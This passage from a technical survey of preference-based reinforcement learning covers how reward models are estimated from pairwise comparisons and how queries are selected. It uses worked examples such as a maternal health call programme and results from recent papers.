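Finding the two best policies is also hard. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this kind of maximisation is computationally intractable even with finitely many states and actions. They draw rewards at random instead, much as DPS does.

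Zhan and colleagues also give a version in which the judge compares two actions in the same state. The answers depend on each action's advantage, which is the total reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus the total from acting optimally throughout. The largest absolute advantage replaces r_max in the bound. If a trajectory's total reward can reach 10 but a single wrong action never lowers the total by more than 1, the factor κ² shrinks from about 485 million to about 26.

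Comparisons within a state require more of the judge, who has to know how things would turn out under the best policy, even though finding that policy is the agent's task. They also can't show whether a call to mother A is worth more than a call to mother B, because they don't link different states.

### Credit within a segment

Deep-learning methods have the same ambiguity, because they train on sums of rewards over segments but usually need a reward for each step. Two recent papers measure how much this ambiguity harms performance on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door.

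In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) learned advantages from comparisons of 64-step segments, then trained policies with either the learned advantage of each step or the total for the whole segment. With 500 comparisons, the policies trained on totals succeeded in 78% of attempts, averaged over ten tasks, compared with 63% to 67% for those trained on single steps. With 50 comparisons, the success rates were 51% to 52% for totals and 40% to 44% for single steps. An expert policy's ranking of segments had a correlation of 0.22 with the ranking by the policies trained on totals and 0.05 with the ranking by those trained on single steps.

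The single-step values were unreliable. The method avoids them, without improving them, by giving every step in a segment the same weight, so a rare mistake in a good segment gets the same credit as the good actions around it. Taranovic and colleagues built their data from four policies of different skill, so good actions tended to occur together. They expect single-step weights to do better when quality varies from one step to the next.

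Shorter segments would narrow the ambiguity, but people may judge them differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses full trajectories because summed rewards poorly predict human choices between short segments, although full trajectories make credit assignment harder.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve single-step rewards with one expert demonstration. They found that a standard model gave nearly the same reward to every step in a segment. A likelier reason than the one they give is that equal rewards fit the comparisons as well as any other rewards with the same sum. They blame the training objective, which they say stops separating two segments once the better one has the higher total reward. But when that total is higher by 1, the objective's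 gradient is still more than half as large as at a tie.

Their method gives more weight to steps that resemble the demonstration. Averaged over eight tasks, this raised the success rate from 45% to 62% with 100 comparisons and from 42% to 69% with 200. With 200 comparisons by real people on two tasks, it reached 56% and 70%, while the better of two rival methods reached 19% and 40%. But an action the expert never takes gets little weight, so the comparisons hardly affect its estimated reward. The method may therefore make reward estimates worse for rare and harmful actions.

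*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) assigns credit to actions without a reward model. Several trajectories start from the same state, and at certain time points the judge compares how they continue from there. An action's credit is the average result of its trajectory's comparisons with the others. Comparing all trajectories at a few time points worked as well as comparing them all at every step and used 10% as many comparisons. Comparing one random pair of trajectories at each step did not work.

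When outcomes are random, this method can favour the wrong action. Yu gives the example of an action that earns 1 with 90% probability and loses 20 with 10% probability. It wins 90% of comparisons against an action that always earns 0, even though it loses 1.1 on average.

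## Estimating rare actions through shared features

If every state-action pair has its own unknown reward, a pair that nobody has compared stays unknown, however many answers the judge gives about other pairs. Staff at the health programme would instead judge a mother who has never had a call by others like her, such as women who live equally far from the clinic.

An agent can do the same if the reward depends on features, which are numbers that describe a state-action pair. In the simplest version, each pair has a vector φ of d features, and its reward is the weighted sum θ · φ, with the same unknown weights θ for all pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one pair to another are θ · x, where x is the first pair's feature vector minus the second's. The equations are the same as for trajectories, with features in place of visit counts, and maximum likelihood again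 estimates θ.

A reward model with fewer unknown parameters needs fewer answers to estimate. If preference probabilities are near one half, the variance of an estimated reward difference, averaged over the comparisons in the data, is about 4d/n for d parameters and n answers. A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires about 1,000 answers with ten features, compared with about 30,000 with a separate reward for each of the programme's 300 calls.

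### A well-covered feature and a barely covered one

Suppose a call has two features, the drop in the mother's engagement over the past month and her distance from the clinic, both scaled from 0 to 1. The judge has compared 400 pairs of calls that differ by 1 in the drop and have the same distance, but only four pairs that differ by 1 in distance and have the same drop. The standard error is then about 0.1 for the weight of the drop and 1.0 for the weight of distance.

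The table gives the standard error of the predicted reward difference between two calls that nobody has compared.

| Difference in drop | Difference in distance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

If mother E has never had a call and differs from the reference call as in the second row, we already know her reward as well as we would after 200 direct comparisons. How well we know it depends on whether the judge has seen the same kinds of difference before.

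Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound of this form for any set of features. Let Σ be the average of x xᵀ over all n comparisons, which they call the data covariance. For two pairs whose features differ by z, their result implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted reward difference is wrong by at most

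C · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²) · √(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z).

The last factor is the length of z measured by the inverse covariance. It is small when z points in a direction that the comparisons cover well and large otherwise. In the example, it is about 1 for a difference in the drop and 10 for a difference in distance, the same ratio as the standard errors. C is an unspecified constant, B is an upper limit on the length of θ, and λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible.

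The constant γ is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p). If no feature vector is longer than L, each reward lies between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by up to 2LB. The proof uses 2LB in the formula for γ, but the lemma's statement uses LB. Replacing LB with 2LB in the statement makes the first part of the bound 18 times as large when LB = 3.

If no comparison varies a feature, the bound for that feature is at least C times B. This gives no information beyond the limit the researchers assumed at the start, so features can't help with an action whose distinctive property never appears in the data.

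The linear model also needs the right features. Suppose a call adds an extra 0.5 to the reward when a mother both lives far away and has lost interest. In the example, the judge saw differences in only one feature at a time. If the other feature was always 0, the model will underestimate the reward of such a call by 0.5 however many answers it gets, and the standard error will not include this error.

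### Small error on the data, large loss in use

A reward estimate can fit the comparisons well on average and still lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has one state and four actions. The reward depends on two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1, 1 | −0.9 | n − 1 with a2 |
| a2 | 1, 0 | −1.0 | n − 1 with a1, one with a3 |
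| a3 | 0, 0 | 0 | one with a2 |
| a4 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | none |

The best action, a4, is the one that nobody has compared. Its reward is still easy to estimate, because a4 differs from a3 exactly as a1 differs from a2, and the judge has compared a1 with a2 many times. The trouble comes from the first feature:

1. The single comparison of a2 with a3 is the only evidence about the first weight.
2. The judge prefers a2, the worse action, with probability 0.27.
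3. If that happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit B allows.
4. Both actions with the first feature, a1 and a2, now appear better than a4. The agent picks one of them and loses at least 1.0.

The expected loss is therefore about 0.27 when n is large, and more comparisons of a1 with a2 don't reduce it. (Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of 0.1, which is enough for their purpose.) But the average squared error over the compared pairs falls towards zero, because the one misleading comparison makes up a shrinking share of the data. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, this error fell as expected but the policy did not improve.

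A low average prediction error over the data therefore doesn't show that a reward is suitable for an agent to optimise. The agent searches for the action with the highest estimated reward, and estimates for actions with very little data are more likely to be far too high. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a learned reward by the true value of the resulting policy, not by prediction error alone.

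### Choosing by the worst plausible reward

Pessimism is a remedy that needs no new data. The agent finds all the weights θ consistent with the answers at some confidence level. It rates each policy by its lowest value under any of these weights and picks the policy with the highest rating.

In the four-action example, the first weight could be anything from very low to very high, so a1 and a2 get low ratings. Action a3 is the reference, so its rating is zero. The rating of a4 is the estimated second weight minus an error margin, which at 95% confidence falls below 0.1 after about 1,500 comparisons of a1 with a2. Until then the agent will usually pick a3, which loses only 0.1.

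Pessimism protects the agent from the effects of its uncertainty but doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If the first weight were 1 instead of −1, a1 would be the best action, with a reward of 1.1. One answer can't rule out a negative weight, so the pessimistic agent would still choose a4 and lose 1.0 every time.

The health programme would face the same choice. Suppose the estimated weights are 0.3 for the drop and 0.8 for distance. Mother E's call is worth 0.38 more than the reference call, with a lower limit of 0.10. A call to mother F, who has no drop but lives at the maximum distance, is worth 0.8 more, with a lower limit of −1.16. Maximum likelihood would choose F for her higher estimate, while pessimism would choose E for her higher lower limit. If the estimates are correct, pessimism gives up 0.42 a day, and because nobody calls F, the programme never gets the comparisons it needs to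 resolve its doubts about distance. An optimistic method such as DOPL would call F because so little is known about her. Pessimism therefore suits an agent that is limited to a fixed set of answers or whose mistakes could do serious harm, and optimism suits one that can experiment safely.

The error margin depends on the baseline the agent measures rewards against. Suppose two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight, so a pessimistic agent that rates each action by itself may rate both extremely low. If it subtracts the features of one action from both, the first weight cancels and the margin becomes finite. Zhu and colleagues suggest subtracting the most common feature vector in the data, which is the same as choosing a common reference pair.

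Zhu and colleagues also prove that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most the estimation error times the length of the best policy's average features relative to the reference, where length is again measured using the inverse covariance. If the answers cover what the best policy does, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If the best policy relies on a barely covered action, as when a1 is best, the bound is too large to be useful.

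Searching over all plausible rewards is usually impractical for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues point out that language-model developers often penalise the trained model for moving away from the original one, and see this penalty as a rough form of pessimism. The penalty discourages rare responses whether or not their rewards are well known.

### What the comparisons have to cover

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends pessimism to rewards that need not be linear and may depend on the whole trajectory. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every candidate reward function that fits the answers almost as well as the best one. It then scores each policy by its smallest margin over a reference policy across these candidates. If the true reward is among the candidates and the reference is the policy that collected the data, the chosen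 policy is, with high probability, at least as good as the reference.

To outperform the old policy, FREEHAND needs data that cover a better policy. For each candidate reward, Zhan and colleagues take its average error on the target policy's trajectories, relative to the reference, and divide it by its root-mean-square error on the trajectories in the data. The largest ratio is the coverage coefficient, and the number of answers required grows with its square.

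Suppose a task has ten steps with two actions each. The data policy picks each action half the time, while the target policy always picks the first. Every action of the target policy is common in the data, but its complete trajectory occurs on average once in 1,024 runs. If the reward can be any function of the trajectory, the squared coefficient can be as high as 1,024. If the reward is a sum over steps, answers about other trajectories also help estimate the target trajectory's reward, and the squared coefficient is only 5.

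Additive rewards don't always solve the problem. Suppose half of the two-day records are "call, call" and half are "wait, wait", but the target policy calls on the first day and waits on the second. Each of its actions appears in half the records, but as with the two hospital calls, we can learn only the combined value of both calls from the answers. Zhan and colleagues prove in general that covering each step separately is not enough when the judge compares trajectories, even if the reward is a sum over steps.

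It is enough, under some further conditions, when the judge compares two actions in the same state. The coverage coefficient is then at most the product of three factors:

- how much more often the best policy visits a state than the data do;
- how much more often it takes its action there than the data do;
- how rarely any action appears in the data as the other half of the comparison, relative to an even spread over all actions.

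This condition is weaker because it applies to one step at a time, so the ratios don't multiply over the length of the trajectory. In the ten-step task, the product is 2. It also applies only to the states the best policy visits, whereas the earlier result by Zhu and colleagues for single actions needed data from all directions of the feature space.

The third factor still requires rare actions to appear in the comparisons. If one of two actions is the alternative in only 1 of every 1,000 comparisons, the factor is 500. Zhan and colleagues consider this requirement mild, since whoever collects the data can choose which actions to show. That is true where someone can stage or describe an action, but less so where the agent has to carry it out first.

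As in REGIME's version for single actions, the judge must know how things would turn out under the best policy. Near-ties between the best action and the others must also be uncommon, because the algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate, without pessimism. If the best action is always better than the others by a clear gap, the number of answers needed grows with 1/ε, where ε is the permitted loss, instead of the usual 1/ε².

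### Responses compared only once

In language-model training, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. Developers usually compare each response only once, so N responses get N/2 comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public ranking of 130 chatbots, which used 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per chatbot.

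If each response is compared only once, the comparison graph consists of N/2 separate edges, each with a single answer. If every response had its own reward, maximum likelihood would make each winner's reward infinitely higher than the loser's and give no information about any other response. All inference about rewards therefore depends on features that responses share. A language model represents each prompt and response by an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a neural network called the reward model turns this list into a reward. The reward model can rate a response that nobody has compared because the response's embedding resembles others in the data.

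Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted preference probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of answers n grows, if the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding. Their bound on the error, which they measure by a version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(−(1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d)).

Here β measures how smooth the reward is, d is the number of embedding dimensions, and α is larger when lopsided comparisons are rarer in the data. For β = 2 and α = 0, halving the bound takes 64 times as many answers with ten dimensions and about 10³⁰¹ times as many with 2,000. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle but can't explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons. They probably work because the reward depends on far fewer directions than the embedding has.

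The guarantee is also an average over the kinds of responses in the data, and the bound for individual reward differences holds only in "a large subset" of the embedding space, which may exclude rare responses. Zhu and colleagues face a similar difficulty with nonlinear rewards, where their bound contains a term for the curvature of the reward function that does not shrink with more answers. They leave open how to remove this term.

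### Which responses to compare

Sun and colleagues give two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. Their convergence result supports comparing responses with similar rewards, for the same reason that Drago and colleagues' query index does. But they also recommend larger differences in reward, because judges then make fewer mistakes.

If each option has its own reward, a comparison is most informative when the two options are equally good. If rewards instead depend on one shared feature, the information about its weight is p(1 − p)x², where p is the probability that the judge picks the better option and x is the difference in the feature between the two options. A larger x increases the information until the judge's choice becomes too predictable. The information peaks at a reward difference of about 2.4, where the judge picks the better option 92% of the time. Very similar and extremely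 different responses are therefore both poor choices for learning shared features.

Two random responses to the same prompt are often too similar for a judge to rank reliably. Sun and colleagues calculate that if rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the judge picks the better response only 67.5% of the time. They suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which usually differ more. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy rises to 72.5%.

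Researchers trained reward models on comparisons either across prompts or within prompts, using six language models and two data sets. An existing reward model with added noise served as the judge. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to a prompt. With 40,000 comparisons, training across prompts led to better picks than training within prompts. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and it largely disappeared when the researchers instead paired the best and worst of ten responses. Random pairs were about as similar in reward as the pairs chosen for their similarity, so the gain probably matters in practice.

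Such comparisons may be harder for people than for a scoring model. There is no obvious way to weigh a good answer to a medical question against a good poem, and the judgment may depend more on the prompts than on the responses. The result is more directly useful for an agent that has to compare calls to different mothers, a task in which comparisons across states are natural.

Sun and colleagues also trained a standard classifier to predict whether a response would win, ignoring which response it was compared with, and used the predicted log-odds as the reward. This worked better than the Bradley-Terry model in most of their tests, but worse when fewer than 10% of the answers were wrong. It is particularly risky for rare actions because, unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the classifier doesn't account for the strength of the opponents. If the judge has compared a rare action only with very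 good ones, the action will have lost most of its comparisons, and the classifier may score it too low.

### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

Recent measurements suggest that reward models generalise much less reliably than they fit their training data. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 cases in which different prompts call for different kinds of response. The best model ranked pairs of responses correctly 70% of the time and found the best response in 49% of cases.

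Reward models for robots are particularly weak on rare failures. *Position* (2026) reports that three leading models ordered outcomes correctly 72% to 77% of the time on simple tasks, such as picking up and placing an object, but did little better than chance on more complex ones. On videos of real robots failing, all three predicted rising rewards even during the failure. The paper attributes this partly to a lack of failures in the training data and argues for collecting more examples of bad behaviour. As in the four-action example, but on a larger scale, the reward is too high where data are scarce.

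Shared features also spread mistakes. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 comparisons from a single field, with labels that favoured the harmful answer. The model trained on medical comparisons then preferred harmful answers in 86% of test cases from other fields, and the model trained on financial comparisons did so in 95%. The medical model's rate was 100% for home safety but 55% for relationships. The models had apparently learned something about harmful answers in general, which would be useful if the labels were correct. Separate rewards for every pair would have kept the effect of the labels, good or bad, within the original field.

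Errors among the highest-scoring outputs matter most, because an agent that optimises the reward ends up producing those outputs. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examined 65 combinations of reward model and task. In six, incorrect answers outweighed correct ones in the top eighth of scores. All six involved the same set of programming problems, one of the five tasks, so this is not a universal failure of current reward models.

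It is hard to establish why reward models perform worse on new data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that reward models trained on labels from a weaker model did worse on other preference data sets. But the data sets differed in prompt and response length, in how often the preferred response was the longer one, and in the standards of the people or models that labelled them. Because these differences occurred together, the study could not isolate a cause.

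One remedy is to reweight old comparisons as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to responses that the current policy produces more often than the original one did. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot training. Reweighting would be unnecessary if the reward model could represent the true reward exactly, because the same parameters θ would fit everywhere, but it helps when the model is an approximation that has to fit some regions better than others. However, a response that was 100 times rarer under the old policy gets 100 times the weight, so a few responses can dominate the estimate, and reweighting cannot help with responses absent from the old data.

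### Preferences inferred from other people

Features can also come from other people's answers. An assistant has no record of a new user's preferences, but other users' answers may show that people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CAPE that is built on this idea. CAPE first learns how preferences correlate from the complete profiles of earlier users. It then asks a new user a few questions, updates its estimate of what kind of person they are, and predicts their answers to all the others.

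A simple version assumes a few types of user. Suppose half of all users are casual and half are formal. A conversational tone appeals to 90% of casual users and 10% of formal ones, while formal definitions appeal to 20% of casual users and 80% of formal ones. Before any question, the chance that a new user wants formal definitions is 50%. If the user rejects a conversational tone, the chance that they are formal rises to 90%, and the chance that they want formal definitions rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, even though they were never asked about definitions. For their main results, Bose and colleagues replaced the types with linear regression, which predicts each preference as a weighted sum of the user's previous answers.

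The CAPE evaluation used medical, mathematical, commonsense and social reasoning problems, with 50 simulated users per problem. The system could ask five questions about criteria chosen from a list of 15, such as tone or level of detail. A typical user cared about only two to four of them. A language model then wrote a response for the predicted profile. The score is 0 for a response written without any knowledge of the user and 100 for one written with the user's full profile.

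| Method | Questions asked | Average score over four fields |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |
| Average preferences of earlier users | 0 | 75.5 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions | 5 | 68.5 |

Most of CAPE's score comes from average user preferences, and the five questions add about 5 points. This comparison is more revealing than the 12-point gap between CAPE and reinforcement learning, which Bose and colleagues emphasise. When the researchers removed the learned correlations, the system could use each answer only for the question asked, and the score barely rose above the average-user baseline. The choice of questions mattered less, since picking them at random required about one extra question.

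The test leaves out the preferences that are hardest to infer. Bose and colleagues removed criteria that fewer than three users cared about, because they could not have evaluated them reliably. CAPE's users also rated one criterion at a time instead of comparing options. They were simulated, and real users may be inconsistent or change their minds. Any such method puts unusual people at a disadvantage, because it treats them as typical until they have answered enough questions. Bose and colleagues recommend letting users see and correct what a system has inferred about them.

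## Selecting queries and reusing answers in practice

The CAPE questionnaire needed only about one more question per user when questions were picked at random. Results in reinforcement learning vary more. In some experiments, choosing queries well halves the number needed, and in others random queries work just as well. An agent can also get by with fewer queries by drawing several labels from each answer, for example by keeping a ranked list of clips.

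### Scoring a query before asking it

A common method is to train several reward models on the same answers, each from a different random start, and ask about the comparison on which their predictions differ most. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) credits this method to Christiano and colleagues, who found that it worsened results on some of their tasks.

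A more principled score is the expected information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about which model is right. Write H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) for the entropy, the uncertainty in bits of an answer with probability p. The information gain is then

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

Suppose two reward models are equally plausible. The table gives each model's probability that the first of two calls wins, and three possible scores.

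| Comparison | Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of the average | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| C with D | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| E with F | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| G with H | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

For the comparison of G with H, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the answer would provide 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about which model is right.

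Entropy also gives the pair A and B the top score, although both models predict a 50% chance of either answer, so no answer could tell them apart. Disagreement avoids that mistake but rates C and D as highly as E and F, even though comparing E and F has three times the information gain. If the judge picks F, which should happen about one time in nine, model 1 becomes 95% likely, whereas no single answer about C and D can make either model more than 60% likely.

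Selecting queries by disagreement or by information gain tends to favour rarely visited pairs, because models with little data about an action often give it different values. But the agent must have recorded the action at least once, and models of the same design can give it the same wrong value.

Neither score measures whether the answer would change what the agent does. QPA, a method from 2023, therefore takes its queries from the agent's recent experience, as Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SENIOR*. The answers are then about what the current policy does, but the agent soon stops asking about anything it has stopped doing, which is the same problem the health programme had with mother A.

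### Asking about simulated runs

A hospital can't try out treatments just to give doctors something to compare, but it does have records of past patients. A method called OPRL asks the judge to compare recorded trajectories, which it picks either at random or by disagreement. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask about simulated trajectories instead. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

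1. It trains five models of the environment on the records and notes where they disagree about what happens next.
2. It trains five reward models on the answers collected so far.
3. For each reward model, it computes the best policy in the learned environment, with a penalty for steps on which the environment models disagree.
4. It simulates ten runs of each policy and finds the two runs whose comparison the reward models disagree about most.
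5. It puts this comparison to the judge and returns to step 2.

Each policy in step 3 could still be the best, so the answers help choose between real candidates. The table gives the number of answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, averaged over six experiments.

| Environment | Recorded runs, random | Recorded runs, by disagreement | Sim-OPRL | New runs in the real environment |
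|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a small artificial problem) | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

In the gridworld, four-rooms and robot tasks, choosing queries by disagreement required 34% to 42% fewer answers than choosing them at random. Sim-OPRL reduced the number by a further 23% to 30%. On the sepsis task, Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many answers as disagreement did, but a method that could try out its policies in the real environment needed only a third as many as Sim-OPRL. Errors in the learned environment therefore increase the number of answers needed, and Pace and colleagues found that larger sets of records reduced this increase.

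All the answers came from the true reward function. Doctors might find synthetic patient histories harder to judge, although Pace and colleagues point out that using them would avoid showing doctors real patients' data.

Sim-OPRL is poorly suited to learning about rare actions, because its penalty keeps the simulated runs away from anything the records barely cover. A treatment that doctors seldom gave will therefore seldom appear in a query. Pace and colleagues conclude that asking about candidate policies is more efficient than maximising information about the reward. This holds for their aim of finding a good policy, but the 225 answers may leave the reward unknown for behaviour outside those policies.

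How much selecting queries by disagreement reduces the number needed also depends on the task. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested OPRL's disagreement rule on eight simulated robot-arm tasks. With 500 answers, the average success rate was 43% for the disagreement rule and 40% for random pairs. With 1,000 answers, the rates were 43% and 44%.

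### Clips with clearly different motion

SENIOR selects clips that should be easy for a person to compare. It ignores disagreement between reward models, because they may disagree about a clip in which a robot arm hardly moves, which gives a person little to go on. It draws pairs of 50-step segments at random and keeps the 30% in which the gripper moves around most. From these, it picks the pairs whose main directions of movement differ most.

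The direction score is the cosine of the angle between two axes of movement, but an axis has no forward or backward direction, so two parallel movements can score as opposites. Using the absolute value of the cosine would fix this.

SENIOR also guides exploration by giving the agent a bonus for gripper positions that are common in the preference data but rare in its own recent experience. The bonus, which fades as training goes on, sends the agent back to promising states it rarely visits. A state unlike anything the judge has seen earns almost no bonus, even if the agent rarely visits it.

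Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six of the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, with 250 or 1,000 answers per task. Adding SENIOR to an existing method, MRN, raised the average success rate from 54% to 97%. The next-best method, MRN with an exploration bonus for uncertain rewards, reached 70%, and QPA reached 53%. On the door-lock task, SENIOR needed 250 answers for a success rate of nearly 100%, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. SENIOR's query rule and its own exploration bonus each improved on MRN when used alone, so better queries account for only part of the gain.

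The judge was a script that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Since no comparison is hard for a script, the experiment doesn't test whether people find distinct clips easier to compare. The selected clips may have helped for another reason, such as covering more states. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, performance dropped sharply. If distinct clips do reduce human error, the benefit could be larger with human judges.

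### Planning with queries in mind

SENIOR and OPRL choose queries from what the agent has recorded. UBP2 (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also plans what to record. At each step, the agent samples 512 sequences of actions, predicts their outcomes with learned models and refines the best ones. A sequence scores highly if its predicted reward is high or if the models' predictions differ for its rewards, its transitions or the value of the state it leads to. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. Like DOPL's optimism, this scoring steers the agent towards rarely visited pairs. Once the queries run out, the agent stops planning and follows a learned policy.

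Every 2,500 steps, the agent picks 12 to 50 comparisons of ten-step segments from everything it has recorded. It scores each comparison by the average predicted probability that the first segment wins, plus the standard deviation of the predictions. In the earlier table, E with F would score 0.99 and G with H 0.90, so the agent would choose E with F, although G with H has six times the information gain. Reversing the order to F with E would cut the score from 0.99 to 0.21.

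The rule thus mostly picks comparisons for which the models predict a clear winner. Nabail and colleagues describe it as favouring segments with high rewards, but a preference probability depends only on the difference between the two segments' rewards. A bad segment paired with a terrible one can score as highly as a good one paired with a bad one.

The tests covered ten Meta-World tasks with 500 to 10,000 answers each, again from a script with access to the true reward. Averaged over all of training, UBP2 succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 62% for MRN and 61% for RUNE, another method that rewards exploration of uncertain states. Removing both optimistic planning and the query rule lowered UBP2's success rate to 63%, while removing only the query rule lowered it to 69%, so the query rule accounts for about half the gain over the version with neither.

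On difficult tasks, the rule also outperformed selection by disagreement and by entropy, even though it is a weak measure of information. Entropy selection had a success rate of 0.1% on door opening, possibly because many ten-step segments look alike and entropy favours pairs that the models score about equally.

When the agent had to learn from images, a method without planning did better than UBP2 on one of two tasks. The query budgets are also large for human judges. At three to five seconds per answer, the 10,000 answers for the hammer task would take 8 to 14 hours, and UBP2's average success rate on that task was only 30%.

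In another test, Nabail and colleagues reversed the bonus after training, so that the agent avoided actions on which the models disagreed. Although disagreement had been useful for deciding what to try, using it to decide what to avoid lowered success rates on all four tasks, including from 78% to 31% for opening a drawer.

### Choosing responses for language models

Recent results for language models are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, and other AI models judged selected pairs. The selection method first picked the prompts where the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities.

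In tests on models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, this active selection did not consistently improve the trained model's win rate against the original model compared with choosing pairs at random. With GPT-5-mini, one of the judges, it did worse than random selection. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long.

Active selection did help in one unstable case. When a two-billion-parameter model was trained on random pairs to avoid harmful responses, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The win rate would not have revealed this problem, because with a weak judge some models won more than 90% of comparisons while their general abilities declined.

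These results are evidence against only one rule for choosing queries. Although Oh and colleagues call their method uncertainty-based, its second step picks the pairs whose outcome the model predicts with the most certainty. The method also had little to choose from, because all the responses to a prompt came from the same model.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger savings. Its two new methods also favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, but use uncertainty estimates to find them. The resulting data sets matched or beat static ones with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because this one used static data sets as its baseline and the other used random pairs written by the current model.

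The extra computing time matters most when an AI model gives the answers, because that time could be used to generate more labels. If each answer takes a doctor several minutes, even a modest reduction in queries may justify the extra computation.

### Several labels from one answer

Suppose the judge has ranked 31 clips. A new clip could go in any of 32 places. The judge first compares it with the 16th clip, then with the middle clip of the half where it belongs, and so on. Each answer halves the number of possible places, so five answers rank the new clip against all 31 others. In general, about log₂(n) queries place a clip among n others and yield n ordered pairs.

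Five answers with two options each have only 32 possible outcomes, however many labels follow from them, so the additional labels add no evidence. The list also omits the size of the gaps between the clips' rewards. In a list without contradictions, the top clips never lose to those below. This violates Ford's condition, so maximum likelihood would push the rewards of the top clips infinitely far from those of the clips below. In practice, limits built into the reward model set the scale.

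Ranking has a clear advantage for rarely visited state-action pairs because the judge compares the same clip with several others, so a single visit yields about five answers instead of one. If the clip contains many other actions, though, it is still unclear which of them led to its rank.

Early versions built only part of a ranked list. SeqRank, from *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023), compares each new clip with either the previous clip or the best so far. A clip that beats the best so far must also be better than every clip the previous best had beaten. Comparing with the best yields an average of about two labels per answer, and comparing with the previous clip yields 1.39. In the worst case, each yields only one. With 1,000 to 20,000 scripted answers per task, comparing with the best raised the average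 success rate on six robot-arm tasks from 66% to 82%.

Choi and colleagues' method, LiRE, builds complete lists and starts a new one after every 100 answers. They report about 11 labels per answer, but most of these come from ties. The judge can call two clips equal, which ends the search immediately, so a typical list had 47 clips in nine groups. Without ties, 100 answers would rank 26 clips and give 3.3 labels per answer. Yet LiRE performed better when the judge made finer distinctions and called fewer ties, so the number of labels per answer is a poor measure of a method's quality.

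With 500 scripted answers, LiRE succeeded in 75% of attempts across the eight tasks, compared with 40% for independent pairs. Some of this gain is unrelated to ranking, because Choi and colleagues also replaced exp(r) with r in the Bradley-Terry formula, which widens the gaps between high rewards. On four tasks, this change alone raised the average success rate from 30% to 49%, and adding the ranked lists raised it to 73%.

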